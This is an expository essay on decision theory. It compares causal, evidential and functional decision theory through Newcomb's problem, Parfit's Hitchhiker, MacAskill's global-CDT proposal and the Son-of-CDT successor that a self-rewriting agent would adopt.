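# Can causal decision theory recommend becoming a one-boxer? Right acts, decision procedures and functional decision theory

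## Newcomb's problem, and the difference between a right act and a good way of deciding

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The usual method is to calculate each option's expected utility, by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products, and then pick the option with the highest total. This leaves open which probabilities to use, which matters when somebody has predicted what the agent will do. According to causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a rival, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision function that has the best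 results, counting every place where anyone runs or predicts that function. FDT agents collect more money than CDT agents in several well-known puzzles, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this heavily in the theory's favour. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Will MacAskill rejected FDT and suggested that CDT could assess dispositions (standing tendencies to act in a certain way) as well as acts, an idea whose structure comes from moral philosophy. The dispute begins with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

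### Two boxes and a predictor

Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or the opaque box alone ("one-boxing"). Some time ago a predictor, whose record in such cases is 99% accurate, forecast her choice. If the predictor expected her to one-box, the million went into the opaque box. If the predictor expected her to two-box, the opaque box stayed empty. The agent knows all this. The payoffs, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, are:

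| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing she does now can change that. In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing. But the predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so she will usually find the opaque box empty and get only $1,000.

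According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. Learning that she had taken one box would be excellent news because it would mean the box was 99% likely to be full, so an evidential decision theorist one-boxes.

An FDT agent also one-boxes, but for a different reason. She thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed way of getting from beliefs and goals to an action. The predictor made the forecast by modelling that function. If the function outputs "one box", she takes one box and the predictor's model very probably gave the same output, so the million is very probably there. If it outputs "two boxes", the model very probably gave that output too, so the million is very probably not there. She prefers the first outcome, so she one-boxes.

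### One formula and three readings of "if"

All three theories tell the agent to maximise the same quantity:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ if a) × U(oⱼ)

Here *a* is an act, the *oⱼ* are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is how much the agent values an outcome, and P(oⱼ if a) is the probability that the outcome comes about if she does *a*. The whole disagreement sits in the word "if". Writing *p* for the probability that the opaque box is full, the three readings give these values in Newcomb's problem:

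| Theory | "If I did this" means | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Suppose I learned that I did it, and update all my beliefs | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | Change the act and its effects, and hold the rest of the world fixed | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| FDT | Change the output of my decision function and whatever depends on that output | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In EDT, "if" means ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome given act). If you one-box, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you two-box, you have a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, so the expected value is $11,000.

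CDT replaces the conditional with an intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares write this with computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which sets the variable for the act to a chosen value, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves every other variable unchanged. The contents of the box are not downstream of the act, so *p* is the same in both calculations. Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever the value of *p*, so the agent doesn't need to know it.

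Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate why someone would prefer an intervention to a conditional with the example of a woman who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she picked up the $1, we can infer that she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if, as things stand, she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would just be poorer. Causal and functional decision theorists agree that she should use the second kind of supposition to decide.

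FDT keeps Pearl's operator but applies it to the output of the agent's decision function. Both her act and the predictor's forecast depend on that output, so in Newcomb's problem FDT gives the same figures as EDT. The two theories differ in other cases, but FDT needs an account of what depends on a function's output before we can say which ones.

### Subjunctive dependence

If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly confident that the other shows 7336 too. Neither calculator influences the other, but both compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. The calculators may differ in design, and an occasional glitch in one weakens the connection without removing it.

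The agent and the predictor's model of her are like the two calculators, and the 1% error rate corresponds to the glitch. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. A mere correlation is not subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink had she bought a green one.

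FDT and EDT disagree about the smoking lesion problem, in which an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent treats her risk of cancer as the same whatever she decides and, like a CDT agent, smokes.

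Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for reasoning about what would follow if a function gave a different output. A function's output is a matter of logic, so supposing it were different is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336. Their equation takes as given a map of what depends on what, and they say that drawing this map from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

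The second calculator can also be a twin instead of a predictor's model. Suppose two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs in Newcomb's table, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. CDT agents defect, while FDT agents cooperate.

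### Parfit's Hitchhiker

The other case that matters for the dispute comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain later but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, so she would keep the money. She can foresee this in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there. EDT does no better, because learning that she is $1,000 poorer is bad news to someone already safe.

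An FDT agent pays because she treats the observation "I am in the city" as an input to her decision function, whereas the CDT agent takes it as settled and compares what can still happen. The FDT agent asks what the function should output on that input, and the driver's judgement in the desert depended on the answer. If the driver errs 1% of the time in either direction, a function that outputs "pay" has an expected cost of $10,990, mostly from the small risk that the driver wrongly disbelieves her. A function that outputs "keep the money" has an expected cost of $990,000.

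A CDT agent who could choose beforehand what she would later do would also choose to pay. But once she arrived in the city, she would see no reason to pay. Moral philosophers have long dealt with a similar split between judging an act and judging the way of deciding that leads to it.

### Criteria and procedures

A *criterion of rightness* states what makes an act right or rational, whether or not anyone consults it when deciding. A *decision procedure* is the method an agent actually uses to decide. MacAskill explains the difference with chess. The standard for winning is to checkmate the opponent's king first, but a player who chose moves using only that standard would play terribly. Decent players rely on other rules, such as keeping the queen back early on and valuing a rook above a bishop. These rules don't define winning, and someone can follow them all and still lose.

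The standard example in ethics is act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. This does not imply that people should decide what to do by calculating total wellbeing. MacAskill suggests that they might do better by almost never lying, being kind to friends and family, and working out how much they can sustainably give to effective charities and then giving it. Learning that utilitarianism is true may even make a person worse by the utilitarian's own standard, for instance if they come across as someone who uses other people. Someone who has never heard of the theory could in principle always act rightly by its criterion.

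The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons why calculating would do worse. People often lack the information they need, getting it may be more trouble than the decision is worth, and they make mistakes. They also cannot trust each other if everyone knows that others will lie or steal whenever the calculation seems to favour it. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) gives an example of how mistakes arise in *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war*. Someone who has promised to ring a tiresome aunt at eight o'clock is then invited to a party. If he has to estimate how much harm breaking the promise would do, he has an incentive to underestimate it.

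A perfect calculator would escape ignorance, error and the effort of calculating, but would still face other people's distrust of how it decides. Philosophers dispute how serious that distrust would be in ordinary life, but it is the reason closest to Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker. The agents in those puzzles calculate flawlessly and lose because somebody else has acted on a forecast of what they will do.

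The same distinction applies to decision theory. One can read "maximise expected utility, causally understood" as a test of an act, however the agent came to choose it, or as instructions to carry out at each decision. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly allow for the second use, describing their equations as, among other things, step-by-step procedures that a person could follow or a programmer could build into a machine.

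### What a theory can assess

A theory can assess motives, rules, characters, dispositions and decision procedures as well as acts. Philosophers use Shelly Kagan's term *evaluative focal point* for the kind of thing a theory assesses. A theory is *direct* about a focal point if it judges things of that kind by their own consequences, and *indirect* if it judges them by way of something else.

Rule-consequentialism, which Brad Hooker has defended at length, does both. In the version Toby Ord sets out in *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything* (2008), the best set of rules is the one whose widespread adoption would lead to the best outcome, and an act is right if it complies with those rules. The theory is therefore direct about rules and indirect about acts. Suppose breaking a promise would do slightly more good than keeping it, but the best rules forbid breaking promises. A rule-consequentialist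 says that breaking it is wrong. An act-consequentialist may recommend the same rule as a decision procedure but will still say that breaking this promise is the right act.

*Global consequentialism* evaluates everything directly by its value. The name comes from Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's *Global Consequentialism* (2000). On their definition, which Ord quotes, the right thing of any kind is the best thing of that kind, and the best is whatever maximises value. So the right act is the one with the most value among those the person could have performed, and the right set of motives is the one whose possession has the most value. The same applies to the rules a person internalises. In its purest form, as Thornley notes in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, the view extends to climates and eye colours. Moderate versions extend only as far as such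 things as motives and decision procedures.

Ord found the definition incomplete. A set of motives has no consequences until someone does something with it, and the best motives for Jane to have may differ from the best motives for Jane to aspire to. He therefore assesses each thing in a *role*, such as "being the motives that Jane has". He also separates "best" from "right". People can sensibly argue over which superpower would be best to have, but no superpower is the right one to have, because what is right must be possible. Similarly, if killing Helen would do less harm than killing anyone else, she is the best person for Maxwell to kill, but he still ought not to kill anyone.

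On Greaves's formulation, for any focal point F and role R, the right F in role R is the one that has better consequences in that role than any alternative F, or than no F at all. Her later chapter, *Global consequentialism* (Greaves 2020), limits this claim to the kinds of thing that can properly be right or wrong, which arguably include decision procedures, motives and character traits as well as acts.

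A global consequentialist reaches each of these verdicts separately, so they can conflict. The right procedure for a person to use may sometimes lead her to do something other than the right act. Greaves raises the question of what the person ought to do in that case, but sets it aside in the 2016 chapter.

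## MacAskill's case for applying CDT to dispositions as well as acts

MacAskill applies global consequentialism to decision theory, replacing the general good with the agent's own expected utility. He begins by objecting to how Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate decision theories.

### What "getting the most utility" ranks

Yudkowsky and Soares compare decision theories by "utility achieved". In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill finds that they use the phrase in several ways. Sometimes they mean the utility FDT agents receive, and sometimes the average payoff if an agent faced the same dilemma repeatedly. Sometimes they mean expected utility, without saying when to calculate it. Most of the passages fit the reading that the best theory is the one that would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime if she ran it.

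This is a test of decision procedures. To conclude from it that one-boxing is rational, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, that an act is rational if the best procedure would output it. Rule-consequentialists take the same step from the best rules to right acts. CDT and EDT instead evaluate each act directly, so MacAskill says that FDT is "not playing the same game". A causal decision theorist can agree that FDT agents end up richer and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act.

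Long before FDT, causal decision theorists had conceded that one-boxers tend to end up richer. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be richly rewarded. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), defended this conclusion against one-boxers who taunted two-boxers with the question in his title. He replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was not there when they chose. He also changed "rewarded" to "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the irrational act caused the reward.

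Lewis did not expect this to convert anyone. He tried to show that even one-boxers must accept the moral, by imagining a predictor who leaves a million only for people who will choose irrationally by the evidential standard. But the story is inconsistent, because once the predictor has convincingly announced that a certain choice comes with a million, making that choice is excellent news, and so EDT recommends it. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a rational person could expect to lose out by being rational, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff. MacAskill's proposal concedes more to one-boxers than Lewis did, because it allows a causal decision theorist to say that one-boxers have the better disposition.

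MacAskill also doubts that FDT wins even as a decision procedure. Which procedure works best depends on what the world is like, and no human brain could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, so people rely on rough heuristics. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, roughly those in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma, but they have no exact definition of fairness. And a defender of CDT will say that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so an appeal to expected utility cannot settle which kind of expected utility to use.

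Abram Demski, who commented on a draft, suggested a sharper measure: expected utility by the agent's prior, the probabilities she holds before she observes anything. MacAskill replied that someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches over hummus, but who has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should choose hummus. Demski correctly answered, in the comments below the post, that the prior is used to rank policies, and that it ranks "choose whichever I turn out to like" above "choose avocado regardless". Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, uses this measure, so MacAskill's charge of vagueness does not apply to UDT. But the measure still ranks policies, and a causal decision theorist can accept the ranking without changing her view of any act.

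### Global CDT and its double verdict

MacAskill defines *global expected utility theory* as the view that, for any evaluative focal point, the right item of that kind is the one that maximises expected utility. *Global CDT* is the version that calculates expected utility causally, so it evaluates acts, dispositions, characters and rules by what they would bring about.

Under Global CDT, defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act, assuming that the other player would put the money to poor use, but the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates. MacAskill says this is the right sort of person to be if, for example, you will face such dilemmas repeatedly, if your chances to cooperate depend on whether you have cooperated before, or if other people can tell what sort of person you are independently of what you do in these dilemmas.

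The first two conditions do not always produce different verdicts on the act and the disposition. If cooperating today brings you partners tomorrow, CDT counts those partners among the effects of today's act, so cooperating may be the right act as well. The verdicts differ when a defection would go unnoticed, or in the last round. Readable character separates them more thoroughly, because other people respond to your disposition before you act. If none of the conditions holds, as in a single round against a stranger who knows nothing about you, a cooperative disposition brings you no benefit, and Global CDT gives no reason to favor it.

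MacAskill says similar things are true of blackmail and Parfit's Hitchhiker. Blackmailers have little reason to threaten someone who visibly never gives in, though paying may be better for her once a threat arrives. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, someone who visibly keeps her word gets a lift out of the desert, though once in the city she would do better to keep the $1,000 she promised.

Ben Garfinkel has extended the point to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which is not among these examples. He uses the label R_CDT for the claim that an act is rational only if it has the highest causal expected utility, and P_CDT for the procedure of taking only acts that are rational under R_CDT. Someone can believe R_CDT and decline to follow P_CDT. If the predictor has not yet examined her, R_CDT implies that she should become a one-boxer, provided she can.

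### The calculation for Newcomb's problem

Suppose that the predictor works by reading the agent's disposition, with 99% accuracy, and that the agent then acts on that disposition. A disposition she has before the prediction is one of its causes, so CDT can credit the disposition with the contents of the box. The one-boxing disposition is then worth $990,000 and the two-boxing disposition $11,000, the same figures that EDT and FDT gave for the two acts. CDT still evaluates the acts as before, with *p* as the probability that the box is full:

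| What CDT evaluates | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition the agent has before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-boxing, $979,000 |
| The act | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | Two-boxing, $1,000 |
| A disposition the agent adopts after the prediction | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | Two-boxing, $1,000 |

The last row is a problem for any simple statement of Global CDT. If an agent first hears of the theory while standing in front of the boxes, becoming a one-boxer then cannot affect the prediction and will cost her $1,000. She would have done better as a one-boxer all along, but that is no reason for her to become one now. "The right disposition is to one-box" is therefore ambiguous. It could refer to the best disposition to have had since before the prediction or the best one to adopt now, and these differ.

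### Having a disposition and adopting one

Ord's notion of a role can mark the difference, since having a disposition and adopting one are different roles. He also describes Fred Feldman's theory that what a person ought to do changes with time. For example, a doctor can treat a patient with two doses of drug A or two of drug B, a week apart. Drug A has fewer side effects, and mixing the drugs is fatal. At the outset she ought to give A both times, but if she has already given B, she ought to give B again. For the same reason, a Global CDT verdict on dispositions must specify a time.

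Thornley makes a related point against global consequentialism. His example is Sarah, a doctor who kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. Suppose the killing has the best consequences. A global consequentialist can say that Sarah acts rightly but ought to have more compassionate motives, since ruthless ones do harm in most other situations. An act-consequentialist can try to make nearly the same claim by saying that Sarah ought to *develop* compassionate motives.

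The translation is imperfect because developing motives takes time, a problem Thornley attributes to Ord. If Sarah started trying to become compassionate just as she was about to operate, she would fail to do the right act now and would still be ruthless for some time afterwards. Thornley answers that act-consequentialists can say that killing the donor is evidence that she has acted wrongly before and will do so again. They can add that compassionate motives make right acts more likely, and that she ought to develop them where the time lag is not a problem. He concludes that global consequentialism has no advantage here.

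Thornley does not discuss Newcomb's problem, but his distinction applies to it. He suggests that people can adopt a new decision procedure more quickly than new motives, which makes time lag less of a problem for procedures. But even an agent who could become a one-boxer instantly would be too late to affect the prediction if the predictor had already examined them.

She might still have reason to change if she expects to meet other predictors. Suppose she can adopt only a general habit of one-boxing, which would apply to today's boxes too. The habit costs her $1,000 today and gains her $979,000 in a later problem whose predictor has not yet examined her. Adopting it is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of one such problem is above roughly 0.1%. A habit that applied only to predictions made after she adopted it would avoid even today's loss. Son-of-CDT, the procedure a CDT agent would choose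 if it could rewrite itself, makes a similar distinction between earlier and later predictions.

Ordinary CDT can also give all of this advice, because adopting a disposition is an act. In *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, McElwee argues that consequentialist claims about things other than acts are generally most plausible when read as claims about the acts that bring those things about. For example, a detective might sleep better for believing that the man in the cells is the murderer. McElwee says this gives the detective no reason to believe it, though it may be a practical reason to bring the belief about. Greaves, who defends global consequentialism, is unsure whether it improves on a view that only says how good or bad motives and procedures are. Global CDT may then add little to CDT beyond a vocabulary for praising dispositions that nobody can choose. That vocabulary is still useful,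 because it lets a causal decision theorist explain what is enviable about one-boxers.

### Which theory to hope a child adopts

Yudkowsky and Soares write that people on every side of the debate would be delighted to learn that their daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents had to hide from their children. MacAskill replies that the theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on her circumstances. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT, but if he knew she did not have the gene, he would hope she followed CDT. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes and he did not know what was inside, he would hope for EDT or FDT, but if he knew and she did not, he would hope for CDT. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory.

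These examples show that no theory is the best one to run in every world, which is all MacAskill needs for his argument against Yudkowsky and Soares. But where he hopes for EDT or FDT, they are a poor guide to what Global CDT recommends, because we hope for whatever would be good news, while Global CDT evaluates dispositions by their effects. Presumably the gene also inclines people to smoke, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. Learning that the daughter follows EDT and will abstain would then be good news, because abstaining is a sign that she lacks the gene. But teaching her EDT would not remove the gene and would only deprive her of a harmless pleasure. Likewise, teaching her to one-box after the predictors are dead would put no money in the boxes.

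Earlier in the same post, MacAskill says that, for CDT, a correlation between an act and a good outcome is "nice to know" but irrelevant to what one should do. CDT must treat such correlations the same way when a parent chooses what to teach. In his other examples, what he would hope his daughter follows is also what CDT recommends teaching her. If he knows that she lacks the gene, teaching her CDT lets her enjoy smoking. If he knows what the boxes hold, teaching her CDT gets her the extra $1,000. If people burn followers of FDT, teaching her anything else keeps her alive.

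### Does Global CDT give inconsistent advice?

An agent with a one-boxing disposition would do best if she took both boxes just this once. The predictor would very probably have filled the opaque box, and her expected winnings would be 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. But someone who reliably does this does not have a one-boxing disposition, and a predictor who reads dispositions well would notice. Global CDT therefore recommends both having a one-boxing disposition and taking both boxes, though nobody can reliably combine the two.

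Robert Adams raised the general problem in "Motive Utilitarianism" (1976). *Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism* (2020) quotes a passage in which he doubts that applying the test of utility directly to everything produces a system that counts as a morality. His reason is that the most useful motives and the most useful acts may not fit together as right motives and right acts should. In his example, Jack visits the cathedral at Chartres wanting only to see as much of it as he can. This motive makes his day better than any other would, but it also keeps him there late, looking at forgettable corners, when he would do better to leave and find a hotel.

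McDougal (2022), in *When a Free Act Costs a Motive*, explains how to turn such a case into a contradiction. Jack ought to have the motive, and he ought to leave early. By the principle philosophers call agglomeration, he ought to do both. "Ought" implies "can", so he can do both, but he can't if his motives determine what he does.

McDougal reports that Greaves has two replies, depending on how we work out what a person ought to do. *Possibilists* look for the best course of action open to him and say that he ought to do whatever it includes. For them, Jack's best possible day includes the motive, which rules out leaving early, so leaving early was not the right act after all. *Actualists* ask what would in fact happen if he did one thing or another. For them, Greaves suggests giving up agglomeration, so that each "ought" can be true without Jack being obliged to do both.

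In Newcomb's problem, before the prediction is made, the agent's best course is to be a one-boxer and, if her disposition determines her act, to take one box. A possibilist should then say that two-boxing is not the right act, which removes the contradiction but also one of MacAskill's two verdicts. After the prediction, two-boxing becomes right again if she can still do it, just as the right second dose changed once the doctor had given the first. Giving up agglomeration instead keeps both verdicts and is closer to what MacAskill says, but it means that no one can fully follow the theory.

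McDougal would prefer to say that Jack is free to leave early, but that the change of motive this requires would do more harm than good. That defence doesn't work in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has already read the agent's disposition, so she loses nothing by changing it at the last moment.

Adams's own objection was that someone in Jack's position cannot be taking right and wrong seriously. Jack knows that leaving would be right but has no inclination to leave, and by the theory's standard it is good that he has none. A one-boxer who believes R_CDT is in a similar position, since she thinks her act is irrational and is glad to be the kind of person who does it. Dropping agglomeration does not answer this objection.

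MacAskill accepts the description, but he objects to the phrase "rational irrationality", which people sometimes use for such behaviour. The phrase goes back to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. MacAskill's objection is that no single thing here is both rational and irrational, since it is rational to take the drug but the man's actions under its influence are irrational.

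Parfit's man has a drug to keep him from reasoning his way back to opening the safe, but a one-boxer who believes R_CDT has no such help. If she consults R_CDT when she faces the boxes, she will see that the second one holds another $1,000. Her disposition has to be strong enough to keep her from taking it even though she still thinks R_CDT is true.

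## What CDT recommends that an agent become, or that a designer build

A program that can rewrite its own code doesn't need Parfit's drug, because it can delete whatever would lead it to reason its way back to two-boxing. A CDT agent with this ability will often have good reason to do so. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, showed that such an agent would turn itself into something other than an FDT agent. If it did become an FDT agent, the two camps would disagree about little except which acts to call rational.

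### The agent about to be copied

In their first case, a CDT agent will soon play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. At t=1 the agent can rewrite its code. At t=2 someone copies it. At t=3 the agent and the copy can each rewrite themselves, and at t=4 they play.

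At t=1 the agent can foresee that two CDT agents will both defect and get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the new code and each will get 2. The copy's cooperation would be an ordinary causal effect of the rewrite, so CDT recommends rewriting. (This assumes that the new code cannot treat the original and the copy differently. If it could, an agent that cared only about the original's winnings would have the copy cooperate and the original defect, for a payoff of 3.)

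Now suppose the agent misses its chance. At t=3 the copy is a separate machine, so changes to the agent's own code won't affect the copy. If *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates, becoming a cooperator is worth 2p and remaining a defector is worth 2p + 1. CDT therefore recommends leaving the code alone, even though the copy is reasoning the same way and will reach the same answer.

The agent wants the same things at t=3 as at t=1, but by t=3 it takes the copy's behaviour as given. Soares and Fallenstein use the term *optimization target* for an agent's preferences combined with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's optimization target changes over time, and at t=1 the agent would prevent the change if it could.

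Soares and Fallenstein credit Brian Skyrms (1982) with the point that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. They trace the term *self-recommending*, for a theory that would choose itself, to Skyrms and to Christopher Meacham (2010), and they cite Burgess (2004) for explaining why CDT recommends paying for a chance to precommit. They conclude that a CDT agent would choose to become an agent that from then on always does whatever would have been best by the causal reasoning available at the moment of the change. Such an agent does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the change but badly in those that began before it.

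### Retro Blackmail

An agent that does badly in old problems may also face new ones of that kind, because anyone who has its original source code can create them. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case they call Retro Blackmail. An honest researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI agent and can use it to predict what the agent will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million to deactivate it. Being risk-averse, the researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can patch its code so that it would refuse to pay. The researcher knows this and has to predict, from the original code, whether the agent will apply the patch.

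Making the forecast amounts to running a second instance of the agent. By CDT's reckoning, the real agent has no influence over that instance, so it faces these outcomes, in millions of dollars:

| | Forecast instance accepts the patch, so no virus | Forecast instance declines the patch, so virus released |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts the patch | 0 | −150 |
| Agent declines the patch | 0 | −100 |

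Declining the patch is never worse than accepting it and may save $50 million, so a CDT agent declines. It would even pay to avoid the patch. If it thinks the forecast instance declines with probability *q*, accepting has an expected cost of *q* × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that *q* could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, in which case the agent would be willing to pay $49 million. But both instances run the same code, so they will make the same choice, and only the top left and bottom right outcomes can happen. An agent that accepts the patch loses nothing, while one that pays $49 million to avoid it then loses another $100 million to the researcher.

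If the researcher were going to copy the code after the patch, CDT would recommend accepting the patch, because it would then be one of the causes of the forecast. But when the researcher uses the original code, nothing the agent does can causally affect another instance started from that code. A CDT agent would therefore decline the patch even if it had the chance long before anyone obtained the code. An FDT agent doesn't need the patch, since it would refuse to pay anyway.

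### Son-of-CDT

The usual description of this successor, Son-of-CDT, is in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, from an online reference site. Suppose that a CDT agent becomes able to rewrite itself at 7am. It will want its later self to follow a logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT and UDT, with respect to correlations that form after 7am. With respect to correlations that formed earlier, it will want its later self to follow CDT. The results differ from FDT's as follows:

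| Situation | Son-of-CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's predictor scans the agent after 7am | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Newcomb's predictor scanned the agent before 7am | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone made after 7am | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone made before 7am | Defects | Cooperates |
| Blackmailer forecasts from code obtained after 7am | Refuses | Refuses |
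| Blackmailer forecasts from the original code | Pays | Refuses |

A CDT agent choosing new code at 7:00 makes an exception for early scans because it regards a prediction based on a 6:59 scan as beyond its influence. It therefore prefers code that will pick up the extra $1,000 in that case, even though the predictor could foresee at 6:59 what the agent would write, and would fill the box if the new code always one-boxed.

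In Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, the agent's new procedure is a single rule, which is to do what it would have precommitted to do in its present situation if it had considered that situation at the time of the change. The agent therefore doesn't need a list of the problems it will face.

### Disputes about the boundary

"After 7am" is only a rough description of the cutoff. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher makes the forecast after the agent has had its chance to change, but a CDT agent still takes the forecast as given because it is based on older code. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, Son-of-CDT acts as if it controlled whatever is logically correlated with its actions, provided that this is causally downstream of the moment when the CDT agent wrote its code. Suppose two predictors both fill their boxes at 9am. One scans the new code, while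 the other infers the new code from a scan taken at 6:59. They make the same prediction, but Son-of-CDT one-boxes for the first predictor and two-boxes for the second. Any agents it builds will keep the same cutoff.

The causal version helps with a disagreement between Garfinkel and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bensinger imagined an election in which people who reason alike can get a better result by coordinating their votes. In his example, a woman who switched from CDT to Son-of-CDT when she turned 20 would coordinate with friends if they had come to think alike during a summer together after that birthday, but not if they had come to think alike the summer before or because they grew up with the same teachers. Bensinger saw no principled reason for the difference. Garfinkel doubted that she would take any of these correlations into account, because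 modifying only herself would not cause a better outcome.

On the causal version, the answer depends on how the friends came to think alike. If they all read the same book that summer, her change at 20 has no effect on their votes, and Garfinkel is right that she would ignore the correlation even though it is recent. If they copied her new way of deciding, or can predict her vote and respond to it, the change affects their votes, and CDT would have counted that effect in favour of changing. Son-of-CDT may therefore be less of a patchwork than Bensinger's example suggests, but it still treats early and late clones differently.

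Another dispute is over whether Son-of-CDT is a definite procedure. In a 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen, Yudkowsky said that CDT agents would converge on one particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT. Cohen replied that it could be "literally anything", depending on facts such as which adversaries the agent is likely to meet. Each position is reasonable under different assumptions about what other agents respond to. If they care only about what an agent does or would do, a rule like Oesterheld's is enough. But if somebody gives large rewards to agents that always choose the first option in alphabetical order, a CDT agent that expects this may become one. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude that case as unfair, but a CDT agent choosing its successor has no reason to ignore it.

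### How much the gap matters

One claim made for *commitment theory*, a July 2026 proposal that treats FDT's advice as advice about what to commit to in advance, is that the difference between Son-of-CDT and FDT may hardly matter for people. To exploit the difference, someone would need a model of a person's earlier self accurate enough to predict whether she would later adopt FDT or a procedure that departs from it only for old predictions. Hardly anyone has been modelled that closely. The claim is less reassuring about software, since a developer or a thief can keep an old copy of the code.

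Our choices may also be correlated with those of agents who have never modelled us. Oesterheld argues that a large enough universe contains many agents who reason much as we do, though we can neither observe nor affect them. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they take ours into account too. A CDT agent would not rewrite itself to cooperate with them, because doing so would not affect how they reason. Anyone who accepts Oesterheld's argument will think that the agent loses a great deal by this, but a causal decision theorist will disagree, since the rewrite would not have caused any of the benefit.

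Commitment theory also comes with an objection to Global CDT, based on a case called *counterfactual mugging*. In Oesterheld's version, a trustworthy and perfect predictor explains the rules and then tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. Paying now gains you nothing, but committing before the toss to pay would have had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A CDT agent would make this commitment if the predictor was going to examine it afterwards.

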